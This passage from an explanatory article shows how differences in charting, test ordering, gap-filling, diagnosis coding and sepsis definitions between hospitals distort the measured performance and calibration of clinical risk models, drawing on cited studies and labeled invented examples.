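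A two-minute record is probably closer to what happened to the patient than an hourly one, apart from false spikes when a sensor slips, and neither study shows that frequent readings are wrong. The distortion arises because the scores' developers set the points using sparser records. A model built on monitor data would err in the opposite direction, making patients at a hospital that charts by hand look healthier than they are. The Dutch team wanted every record in regional and national databases to be labeled to show whether staff or a computer had charted it.

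Collecting readings over a longer window has a similar effect to taking more of them. Tunnell, Millar and Smith, in *The effect of lead time bias on severity of illness scoring*, added pre-admission readings to the records of 76 intensive care patients. APACHE II scores rose by up to 14 points and the estimated risk of death by up to 42.7%, partly because there were more readings, but also because patients are often at their worst before treatment starts. A hospital whose emergency department shares a computer record with intensive care may therefore appear to admit sicker patients than one that keeps the records separate.

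Some evidence suggests that the time window does not have a large effect on scores. When APACHE's developers built the third version, they compared scores based on admission values with scores based on the worst values over 24 hours and found no significant difference between the averages, possibly because many patients are at their worst on arrival. But they compared readings taken at different times, so their result does not show how scores change when one hospital takes ten times as many readings as another.

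### What it means that somebody ordered a test

A model can also use the number of readings as information about the people who took them. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) uses the term selective measurement for cases where the decision to record a predictor depends on the patient's characteristics or disease, and not on chance alone. Doctors order tests after seeing the patient, so an order reflects a general worry or sometimes a suspicion of the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

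The 4 am white cell count was one example from Agniel and colleagues' analysis of 272 types of laboratory test. For 233 of them (86%), whether a patient had the test predicted survival three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race and without considering the result. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 types and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests from routine check-ups. Patients who had a white cell count had 1.45 times the odds of death of those who did not.

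They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same type. For 174 types of test, either the result or the timing improved on age, sex and race in predicting survival, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). The share is 56% if the 36 types for which neither helped are included. The time since the previous test was often the most useful single item. Among patients with a normal white cell count less than a day after an earlier one, 78.9% survived, compared with 97.4% of those with an abnormally low count whose previous test was at least a year earlier.

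Agniel and colleagues deliberately limited each model to one type of test. A full model would also include diagnoses, drugs and other results, so timing would probably add less. They also warn that a model built on these patterns might be useful only at the two Boston hospitals that supplied the data.

How often staff take measurements depends on more than how worried they are about a patient. *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) analysed 23,426 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, adjusting for severity of illness and other characteristics. In the first 24 hours, patients over 65 had an average of 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. Laboratory tests, by contrast, became less frequent with age. White patients had an average of 34.2 blood pressure readings, Black patients 32.8 and Hispanic patients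 32.4. The severity score is crude, so some of these differences may still come from illness. But a model that treats a high count as a sign of danger would also pick up the other influences on the count, which may differ at another hospital.

### The same test in Boston and Memphis

Hospitals can differ greatly in how often they test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. In intensive care records, 66% of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston had a lactate test in the first 24 hours, compared with 11% at Methodist Le Bonheur, a health system in Memphis. The table compares these figures with the share of patients who later needed vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. It leaves out patients who received vasopressors in the first six hours.

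| | Boston | Memphis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care admissions | 12,999 | 2,137 |
| Had a lactate test in the first 24 hours | 66% | 11% |
| Needed vasopressors, among those tested | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| Needed vasopressors, among those not tested | 5.2% | 11.2% |

Doctors in Boston test most intensive care patients for lactate and tend to skip those who seem well, so a missing test there is reassuring. Hardly any patients in Memphis get the test, so its absence means little. A model that learned the Boston pattern would underestimate the danger to most intensive care patients in Memphis.

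Researchers used these records to build models that predict, 1 to 12 hours ahead, whether a patient will start on vasopressors. Some predictors described the patient's body, namely age and the latest values of 30 vital signs and blood tests. The other 35 were measurement indicators, which record only whether or how recently staff measured something. The researchers trained separate models on intensive care patients in Boston, intensive care patients in Memphis and general ward patients in Memphis, and tested each on all three groups.

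The models that used both physiological values and indicators always did best on the patients who supplied their training data. When predicting four hours ahead, they had an AUROC of 0.889 in Boston intensive care, 0.822 in Memphis intensive care and 0.862 on the Memphis wards. They did much worse outside their own hospital. Boston models that used only the indicators were often no better than chance in Memphis. Adding indicators to the physiological values helped Boston models in only 2 of 24 comparisons on Memphis patients. It helped in 21 of 24 when models trained on the Memphis wards were tested in Memphis intensive care, or the reverse, presumably because staff in the same hospital share more habits.

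The researchers then trained models with the indicators but ignored the indicators when making predictions elsewhere. For the Boston models, this consistently worked better than keeping the indicators, and often better than training without them. This is probably because the indicators account for the effect of the decision to measure, so the weights on the measured values reflect the illness more accurately. The Boston model trained without indicators learned an implausible relationship between blood pressure and the need for vasopressors, while the one trained with them learned the expected relationship, that low pressure means more risk.

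This method is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. It clearly helped only the Boston models, while the full version usually did best for the Memphis models. The researchers also thought of it after seeing their first results. Ignoring 35 terms changes the size of the predicted risks as well as their order, so a hospital that adopted the method would need to check calibration again.

### Testing the idea at 204 hospitals

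Two hospitals can differ in many ways, so a comparison across many hospitals is useful. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths in hospital. The basic model used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second model added trends and variability, and a third also added how often and when measurements were taken. Pike left coma scores out of all three because the databases differed in how they handled patients who could not be assessed.

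Pike compared the models by log loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the further it is from what happened, so lower is better. The table shows how log loss changed when Pike added the frequency and timing of measurements to the model that already included trends.

| Training patients | Test patients | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital | Later patients at the same hospital | −0.0056 (better) |
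| One Boston hospital | 204 other hospitals | +0.0011 (no clear change) |
| Many hospitals | Hospitals left out of the training | −0.0040 (better) |
| Many hospitals | Earlier patients at the Boston hospital | −0.0054 (better) |
| Many hospitals | Later patients at the Boston hospital | −0.0038 (better) |

Measurement patterns improved the Boston model's predictions in Boston but not elsewhere, which agrees with the results from Memphis. When Pike gave each of the 204 hospitals equal weight, the patterns made the predictions slightly worse. But the patterns did help models trained at many hospitals, even when those models were tested at hospitals outside their training data. This was still true when the training set was cut to the size of the Boston one, and adding more Boston patients did not make the patterns useful to the Boston model elsewhere. Variety in the training data therefore seems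 to matter more than the amount, although the two databases also differ in their patients and definitions.

Measurement patterns added little even at the Boston model's own hospital, where they raised its AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. Trends in the measured values helped more, raising its AUROC at the other hospitals from 0.790 to 0.819. Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test can be more predictive than its result, but timing can still add little to a model that has hundreds of predictors.

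Pike also deleted readings at random to imitate hospitals that measure less. When half the readings remained, the benefit of measurement patterns disappeared, and when a quarter remained, the patterns made predictions worse. Retraining on equally thinned records restored the benefit, so the problem was the mismatch between training and use, as in the simulations by Luijken and colleagues. However, the retrained models did worse on complete records.

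For the same number of readings, keeping those spread evenly over the 48 hours gave a lower log loss than keeping a random selection, by 0.043 for the model with measurement patterns and 0.007 for the one without. The same model could therefore perform quite differently at two hospitals that take equally many readings if one takes them at regular intervals and the other in bursts. Deleting readings at random only roughly imitates a hospital that measures less, because staff choose which patients to skip.

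Another approach is to model the measurement process, including when staff take measurements and which ones they choose. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does this with a neural network and treats weekends, when hospitals work differently, as a natural experiment. The method made predictions more transferable in that setting, but the data came from a single hospital and the theoretical argument covers only small changes in measurement habits.

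### How much charting depends on the hospital

These problems matter because hospitals chart at different rates. Mikkelsen counted nurses' heart rate entries in the first 24 hours of 88,560 stays at 60 American hospitals. The hospital accounted for 35.4% of the variance in the counts, and the unit within the hospital for 4.3%. Those figures exaggerate the contrast, and a method that does not depend on the order in which the factors enter the calculation gave 31.8% and 11.0%. Twenty-six of the hospitals supplied data from only one type of unit, so nobody can separate the two effects there. Even so, the hospital clearly had more influence than the unit. The typical interval between entries ranged from 15 minutes at some hospitals to an hour at others.

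This makes a single threshold for all hospitals misleading. Mikkelsen flagged the tenth of stays with the fewest entries across all hospitals, as one might to find patients who received too little attention. Only 52.5% of these stays were also in the lowest group within their own hospital. Six hospitals supplied half of all the flagged stays, while 15 others had fewer than 1% of their patients flagged. The flag therefore mostly picked out particular hospitals. A model that uses the number of entries as a predictor would have the same problem.

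Switching from the nurses' table to the monitors' also changes which patients get flagged. Of the stays with the fewest monitor readings, 10.6% were also among those with the fewest nurse entries, compared with 10.5% expected by chance. Counts from a single source can also be inflated. Searching the Boston database for items labelled "heart rate" returns the alarm limits that staff set on the monitors as well as the readings, and including those limits raises the average count from 25.9 to 31.5.

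Mikkelsen warns against attributing all the variation between hospitals to recording practice. Mikkelsen arrived at the 60 hospitals by excluding eight where the typical patient had only 3 to 9 nurse entries in 24 hours. Intensive care nurses usually chart about once an hour, so these eight had probably sent only part of their charting to the database. Excluding them lowered the hospital's share of the variance from 0.441 to 0.354 for entry counts and from 0.763 to 0.251 for the typical interval between entries. The exclusion was added during peer review, and the paper reports the figures with and without it.

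The remaining differences may also reflect incomplete data, software that prompts staff to chart every hour or every two hours, or a remote monitoring team that takes over some of the nurses' work. The database does not record any of these. The cause may not matter much when comparing models, since a missing reading has the same effect however it went missing. It does matter for fixing the problem, because training nurses will not repair a faulty data export.

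Sparse charting also has no stable link with death. With minimal adjustment, the odds of death for patients with the fewest entries were 0.66 times those for other patients. The odds ratio was 1.38 after adjustment for APACHE IV and 1.11 after adjustment for a score built from vital signs. Mikkelsen declined to interpret any of these results because the vital signs used to measure severity come from the same charting as the entry count.

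### Filling the gaps

Most models need a value for every predictor, so someone has to decide how to handle missing values, which are common. Bilirubin, a marker of liver function used in several severity scores, was recorded in the first 24 hours for 43.5% of stays in the Boston database and 37.1% in the multi-hospital database. Norway's intensive care registry makes reporting of bilirubin, bicarbonate and urea voluntary because some units do not measure them routinely.

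A common solution is to replace a missing measurement with a normal value, as the study comparing Boston with Memphis did. This makes sense if doctors omit a test only when they have good reason to expect a normal result. It fails when a hospital omits the test for other reasons, such as cost or a laboratory that closes at night.

In an invented example, three hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have high bilirubin. The risk of death is 20% for those 100 and 10% for everyone else, so 110 patients die at each hospital. Hospital A tests everybody. Hospital B tests 400 patients and finds 60 of the 100 with high bilirubin. Hospital C tests 100 and finds 20. The table also shows a different way to fill gaps, in which untested patients get the average result of the tested patients at the same hospital. For simplicity, the model's predicted risk rises in proportion to the result.

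| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| High results found | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Expected deaths, gaps filled with normal values | 110 | 106 | 102 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Expected deaths, gaps filled with the average | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Replacing missing results with normal values makes hospitals that test little look worse, because the model misses illness that nobody tested for. Using averages makes them look better, because doctors choose sicker patients to test and the model then assumes that untested patients are just as sick. These distortions arise even though care is identical at all three hospitals. The model also ranks patients less accurately at B and C, because it cannot distinguish an undetected high result from a normal one.

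No hospital tests every patient, so the fair reference point is how often the hospitals that supplied the training data tested theirs. A hospital that tests more often than they did will have more expected deaths, and so a lower ratio of observed to expected deaths. More frequent readings also lower the ratio, because they make the worst recorded value more extreme. A hospital can therefore improve its apparent mortality by ordering more tests, even if the results never change anyone's treatment.

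Analysts can avoid filling gaps by leaving out patients with too little data, but this changes who is in the comparison. Rusanov and colleagues found that sicker patients have longer records, so requiring a minimum amount of data tends to select them. Such a rule can also remove whole hospitals. Mikkelsen required at least three heart rate entries in 24 hours, which excluded 0.12% of stays at the Boston hospital and 10.2% in the multi-hospital database, including every patient at six hospitals. The excluded patients were similar in age and length of stay to those who remained, so this rule selected mainly by hospital and hardly at all by illness.

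## Outcomes that depend on what was diagnosed and coded

Death is an easy outcome label for judging a model because every hospital notices it and records it in much the same way. Many models predict less clear-cut conditions, such as sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection), kidney injury or a blood clot. A patient with one of these gets the label only if somebody recognised the illness, wrote it down and chose the right code, or ordered the test that shows it. Hospitals differ at each step, so a model can make the same correct prediction at two hospitals and have it counted as correct at only one.

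*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) traced these steps at ten German hospitals. Study doctors reread 10,334 charts from 2015 to 2017 and identified the patients who met the criteria for severe sepsis, meaning an infection with organ failure. The treating doctors had used the word "sepsis" in only half of those patients' records. Of the patients whose records used the word, 62% got a matching code, compared with 8% of the rest. The sensitivity of the codes, meaning the share of real cases that have one, ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across the hospitals. Hospitals whose doctors named sepsis more often also coded it more often. Schwarzkopf and colleagues think many named cases went uncoded because a sepsis diagnosis often does not increase what a German hospital is paid.

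### When the errors have nothing to do with the score

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a set of labels is the share of positive labels that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative labels that are correct. If some labels are wrong, some of the pairs of patients that the AUROC compares do not consist of one patient with sepsis and one without. In the table, A is the model's true AUROC.

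| Patient with the label | Patient without the label | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has sepsis | No sepsis | PPV × NPV | A |
| Has sepsis | Has sepsis | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| No sepsis | No sepsis | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |
| No sepsis | Has sepsis | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives

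observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The derivation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's score. Septic patients with and without a sepsis code must have the same distribution of scores, and the same must be true of coded and uncoded patients who don't have sepsis.

A model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have an observed AUROC of 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.72, or about 0.72, at a hospital where the PPV is 0.75 and the NPV 0.97. At a hospital where they are 0.95 and 0.99, the same model on the same patients would have an observed AUROC of 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.94, or about 0.78. This gap is about ten times the gain that Pike got at the Boston hospital by adding measurement patterns. Within one hospital, the formula moves every model's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so it does not change which of two models does better, but it does undermine a comparison of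 one model at two hospitals.

To see the effect of undercoding in patient counts, suppose two hospitals each admit 100,000 patients, of whom 3.3% have severe sepsis, the rate that Schwarzkopf and colleagues found in the charts. Both hospitals wrongly give a sepsis code to 0.2% of patients without it, as in the German data. One hospital codes 58.5% of its real cases and the other codes 10.7%. The model has a true AUROC of 0.80, its predicted risks are correct on average, and its alarm goes off for 60% of patients with sepsis and 18% of the rest.

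| | All labels correct | Codes 58.5% of cases | Codes 10.7% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the label | 3,300 | 2,124 | 546 |
| PPV of the label | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| NPV of the label | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Share of alarms that match a label | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Predicted cases divided by labelled cases | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

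The AUROC falls mainly because each hospital has about 193 wrong codes, which make up 9% of the labels at the hospital that codes more and 35% at the one that codes less. The missed cases barely affect the AUROC because they are a small fraction of the 97,000 or more patients without a label. The false positive rate hardly changes, so an evaluator who checked only that rate would not notice the problem.

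Undercoding distorts calibration most. A model whose predictions are exactly right will predict 1.6 times as many cases as one hospital records and six times as many as the other records. An analyst who recalibrated the model to the second hospital's labels would build that hospital's undercoding into its predictions.

### When a hospital codes only its sickest patients

The formula fails if doctors and coders are more likely to record sepsis in very ill patients. Those patients also tend to get the highest scores from the model, so the errors are related to the score, and the observed AUROC can rise above the true one.

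Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have severe sepsis and 200 have mild sepsis. The model gives a severe case a higher score than a patient without sepsis 95% of the time. For a mild case the figure is 65%, so the true AUROC is the average of the two, 0.80. A severe case outscores a mild one 90% of the time. The observed AUROC depends on which patients get a code:

| Which patients get a sepsis code | Patients with the label | Observed AUROC |
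|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 200 of the 400, chosen at random | 200 | 0.79 |
| Only the 200 severe cases | 200 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the analyst compares severe cases with 9,600 patients who do not have sepsis and 200 who have uncoded mild sepsis. The AUROC is (9,600 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.90) ÷ 9,800, or 0.95. The model still detects mild sepsis poorly, but the analyst now counts the mild cases as non-cases. If this hospital then taught its staff to recognise and code mild sepsis, the AUROC would drop from 0.95 to 0.80, and a manager might conclude that the model had deteriorated.

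There is good evidence that coding favours severe cases. In the German hospitals, 41.9% of patients with a severe sepsis code died, compared with 27.8% of all patients whose charts showed severe sepsis. Codes also covered 39% of the cases treated in intensive care but 25% of those treated elsewhere.

Evidence that this raises published AUROCs is weaker. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found higher pooled discrimination in studies that took their labels from diagnosis codes than in those that used Sepsis-3, a definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. It suggests that codes correspond to later states that clinicians have confirmed, while Sepsis-3 is closer to early physiological signs. Another review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, notes that a broader label may include milder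 cases that are harder to tell from other intensive care patients. Both explanations fit the example, but the studies in a meta-analysis also differ in their patients, models and size, so coding may not account for the whole difference.

Wrong codes and missing mild cases can also occur together at one hospital, and they push the AUROC in opposite directions. An AUROC close to the one the developer reported is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's labels are sound.

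### How much sepsis coding varies between hospitals

Researchers can avoid depending on coders by building the label from test results and treatments. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, did this with records from 409 American hospitals. Their criteria for sepsis require a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital) and a sign of organ failure within two days of the culture. These signs include drugs to raise blood pressure, a ventilator, or abnormal results for the kidneys, liver, platelets or lactate. Of 2.9 million adult admissions in 2014, 6.0% met the criteria.

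Doctors on the study team checked both kinds of label against 510 full charts from five hospitals in Massachusetts and Georgia. They did not know which patients had met the criteria or had a code.

| Label | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Specific codes for severe sepsis or septic shock | 32.3% | 75.2% |
| Those codes, or a code for infection plus one for organ failure | 66.0% | 31.0% |
| Clinical criteria | 69.7% | 70.4% |

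The clinical criteria found twice as many real cases as the specific codes, but by the formula they are no better for measuring a model's AUROC. A model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have about 0.71 with the criteria, given the NPV of 98.0% that Rhee and colleagues report, and about 0.72 with the codes, if their NPV is 97%. The criteria do help calibration, because they count more of the real cases, and they depend less on the habits of each hospital's coders. The chart review is also a strict test, so the PPV rose to 87.9% when Rhee and colleagues counted patients as septic if the treating doctors had suspected an infection, even if the reviewers later disagreed.

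From 2009 to 2014, the share of patients with specific sepsis codes rose by 10.3% a year, while the share who met the clinical criteria was flat (+0.6% a year, which could be chance). In-hospital mortality fell by 7.0% a year among coded patients, compared with 3.3% among patients who met the criteria. The share of patients meeting the criteria who had a specific code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. Rhee and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to better recognition of sepsis, including milder cases. Growth of 10.3% a year compounds to 63% over five years, so a model that was well calibrated to the 2009 codes would have appeared to predict far too few cases by 2014.

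Recording practice still affects clinical criteria, because they depend on which tests doctors order. More than half of the patients who met the criteria in 2014 had a raised lactate. Outside the veterans' hospitals, dropping the lactate criterion cut the number of cases by 23%. Rhee and colleagues left it out of their main trend analysis because lactate testing was becoming more common, and when they put it back, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year. They also treated missing test results as normal, so the same criteria would identify fewer cases at the Memphis health system, where doctors seldom test for lactate, than at the Boston hospital.

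In a later study, *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*, Rhee, Jentzsch and colleagues (2019) compared codes with clinical criteria at each of 193 American hospitals, across 4.3 million adult stays in total. They used a statistical adjustment to keep random variation from exaggerating the differences between hospitals.

| Condition | Median sensitivity of a hospital's codes | Range between hospitals |
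|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 30% | 5–54% |
| Acute kidney injury | 66% | 26–84% |
| Shock | 66% | 29–84% |
| Low platelets | 39% | 16–60% |
| Liver injury | 36% | 29–44% |

The choice of label also changed how hospitals compared with each other. The correlation between the coded and clinical estimates was 0.64 for a hospital's sepsis rate and 0.61 for the death rate of its sepsis patients. Of the hospitals in the quarter with the lowest sepsis mortality according to codes, 46% moved to a worse quarter when the researchers used clinical data. About 75% would have moved if the two rankings had been unrelated, so the coded ranking does carry some information.

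Missing codes for a patient's other illnesses affect the expected deaths in a comparison of hospitals, but here the codes determine whose deaths are counted. Schwarzkopf and colleagues separated the two effects by calculating each German hospital's risk-adjusted sepsis mortality in several ways. When they identified sepsis patients from charts and took only the other risk factors from codes, the results agreed closely with a calculation based entirely on charts (a correlation of 0.91). When they also used codes to identify the patients, the correlation fell to 0.09. The 0.09 is very uncertain because there were only ten hospitals, and an ordinary 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, which includes the American result. The ten were large university or teaching hospitals that had volunteered through research and quality networks.

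### Two children's hospitals with similar patients

Sepsis is hard to define, so some of the disagreement may come from the disease itself. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, chose seven conditions that a laboratory result more or less defines, such as high potassium. They compared 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford. The groups had the same median age and a similar mix of boys and girls.

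Each admission had one label based on blood tests and another based on diagnosis codes. The laboratory figures in the table use the mildest of the fixed thresholds, which were the same at both hospitals.

| Condition | Laboratory label: Toronto | Laboratory label: Stanford | Odds ratio | Code: Toronto | Code: Stanford | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 1.8 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 |
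| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 |
| Low blood sugar | 6.5% | 8.9% | 1.5 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| Low sodium | 10.4% | 22.9% | 2.6 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
| Low neutrophils | 8.2% | 7.8% | 0.9 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 |
| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 |

The odds of a label are the share of admissions that have it divided by the share that do not. Each ratio is the odds at Stanford divided by the odds in Toronto, adjusted for age group and repeat admissions of the same child. The ratio of 18.4 for high potassium means that the odds of having the code were about 18 times as high for an admission at Stanford as for one in Toronto. The ratio does not measure how accurate the codes were, and because Guo and colleagues did not adjust for test results, it does not compare children with the same potassium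 level. Abnormal results were more common at Stanford, but the laboratory ratio of 1.3 suggests that this explains only a little of the difference. The estimate of 18.4 is imprecise, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 10.1 to 33.4.

These differences could make an external validation unreliable. A test of a high-potassium model against diagnosis codes in Toronto would have 38 cases among 59,298 admissions, too few by the rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite. But 810 admissions had a potassium level above 7, which is dangerously high. Even if all 38 codes belonged to those children, the test would count more than 95% of the severe cases as not having the condition.

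Codes in Toronto were also a poor guide to which wards had more patients with the condition. The rank correlation between a unit's abnormal results and its codes was 0.51 to 0.87 at Stanford, depending on the condition, but 0.01 to 0.36 in Toronto. A model could therefore seem to work on one Toronto ward and fail on another because staff on the two wards record diagnoses differently.

Labels based on laboratory results also depend on how often a hospital tests and which reference ranges it uses. Toronto did fewer tests of every type per day, which gave it fewer chances to find an abnormal result. By each hospital's own reference range, low platelets were more common in Toronto (18.0% against 15.6%), but by the shared threshold they were more common at Stanford. The same reversal occurred for high potassium. A developer who uses the "abnormal" flags in the record instead of the measured values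 brings this difference into the labels.

### Finding more clots by looking for them

Blood clots in the legs or lungs are a common complication of surgery, and doctors usually need a scan to confirm one. Some hospitals scan readily, while others wait for clear symptoms. This produces surveillance bias, in which hospitals that scan more find more clots.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, studied 954,926 Medicare patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 American hospitals. They divided the hospitals into quarters by how often staff scanned for clots. Hospitals in the lowest quarter did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and had a risk-adjusted rate of 5.0 clots per 1,000, compared with 167 scans and 13.5 clots in the highest quarter.

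The highest quarter did about five times as many scans but found fewer than three times as many clots, so the yield fell from roughly 16 clots per 100 scans to 8. This would be expected if the additional scans went to patients with weaker symptoms, although hospitals that scanned more may also have had more patients with clots. Other findings also suggest that recorded clot rates depend on scanning. Hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%), yet had more recorded clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, then repeated the analysis with outcomes from clinical data and more detailed risk adjustment. The scanning rate was still the main factor, and no other hospital characteristic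 had a significant association.

For a model that predicts clots, this distorts both comparisons. If its predictions match the clot rate in the lowest quarter of hospitals, the highest quarter will have 2.7 times as many clots as predicted. That excess would look like poor care at the hospitals in the highest quarter, or like a model that underestimates risk.

The effect on the AUROC depends on which clots go unnoticed. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, reports clots in 5.5% of patients in four studies where doctors scanned only when they had a clinical reason, 15.1% in a study with one routine scan, and 20.7% in a study with two routine scans a week. Suppose that 20.7% is the true rate everywhere and that hospitals without routine scans find 5.5%, with no false positives. Their labels then have an NPV of 0.84, and if they miss clots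 at random, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have an AUROC of 0.75. Missed cases matter more here than in the sepsis example because the condition is much more common.

However, they probably do not miss clots at random. Doctors are more likely to scan patients with known risk factors, such as cancer or an earlier clot, and a model would use the same factors as predictors. The missed clots would then mostly be in patients with low scores, and the AUROC would rise instead. It is also unclear which label is right. According to the review, routine scanning consistently finds more leg clots without reducing the number that reach the lungs, so some of the extra clots may not matter to patients.

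### One disease, several definitions

Even hospitals with identical records can get different results if their analysts define the outcome differently. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, but it does not fix the moment when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tested three interpretations that other researchers had used. These set the start of sepsis at the moment when the organs start to fail, when doctors first suspect an infection, or whichever comes first. Using intensive care records from one Boston hospital, the researchers trained three types of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The table shows each model's AUROC.

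| Model | Organ failure | Suspected infection | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The decision trees performed best under every definition. But the worst model under the second definition scored 0.844, higher than the best model under the third, which scored 0.829. Anyone who compared two papers without noticing that their definitions differed could pick the wrong model.

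Much of the gap came from which patients stayed in the study. Cohen and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of arriving, which removes more patients when the definition places the start of sepsis earlier. When they applied the strictest exclusion to all three definitions, the neural network still did better under the second definition than the third, but the difference shrank from 0.063 to 0.012. The exclusion rule can therefore matter more than the definition itself, and papers often describe it less prominently.

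Larger differences appear when the definitions come from different institutions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one model on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. It was the second version of a widely used model from the records company Epic; the first version was trained on billing codes. Clinicians could not see the scores during the study. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same scores against three definitions: SEP-1, which American regulators use in hospital quality reporting; Sepsis-3, on which they had trained the model; and the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition based on blood cultures, antibiotics and organ failure.

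| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2,366 | 5,832 | 3,881 |
| AUROC, all visits | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, academic hospitals | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, community hospitals | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The model's AUROC was not highest on the definition it was trained on, possibly because SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs and blood results, which the model also uses as predictors, while the Adult Sepsis Event depends more on what doctors chose to order. The definition with the best result also depends on the measure. At every threshold, the model's alarms were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition labels more patients as septic.

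Whether the model works worse at academic hospitals than at community hospitals also depends largely on which definition of sepsis the evaluator picks. Under SEP-1, the model did almost equally well at both, with a gap of 0.01. Under the Adult Sepsis Event, the gap was 0.05, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. All nine hospitals use the same records system, and the researchers applied each definition the same way everywhere.

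## Predictions scored after clinicians have already acted

Definitions of sepsis also disagree about when the illness begins. This matters for models that rescore patients throughout a hospital stay and can produce hundreds of scores for one person. To calculate a single AUROC, evaluators usually take each patient's highest score before the recorded onset, which they call time zero. If time zero falls after doctors have started testing or treating the patient, some of the scores that count in the model's favour will reflect what the doctors did.

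### One patient, three starting times

This invented timeline covers the day before the woman with pneumonia needed a ventilator. A model rescores her every 15 minutes, uses doctors' orders among its predictors and raises an alarm at a score of 6.

| Time | What happens | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She arrives on the ward | 3 |
| 11:30 | A nurse measures a low blood pressure and notes it on paper | 4 |
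| 12:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures | 4 |
| 12:30 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 12:45 | The model's next score includes the antibiotics, and the alarm goes off | 9 |
| 13:15 | The nurse types in the 11:30 blood pressure | 10 |
| 14:30 | Blood tests show failing kidneys, so she now meets the criteria for sepsis | 14 |
| Six days later | She goes home and a coder adds a sepsis code | |

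The result of the evaluation depends on which of these moments is time zero.

| Time zero | Highest score before it | Result | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order (12:00) | 4 | Missed | 45 minutes late |
| Criteria met (14:30) | 10 | Caught | 1 hour 45 minutes early |
| Discharge, because the code has no time of its own | 14 | Caught | Six days early |

The doctor acted before the alarm in every row, so the alarm told the staff nothing new.

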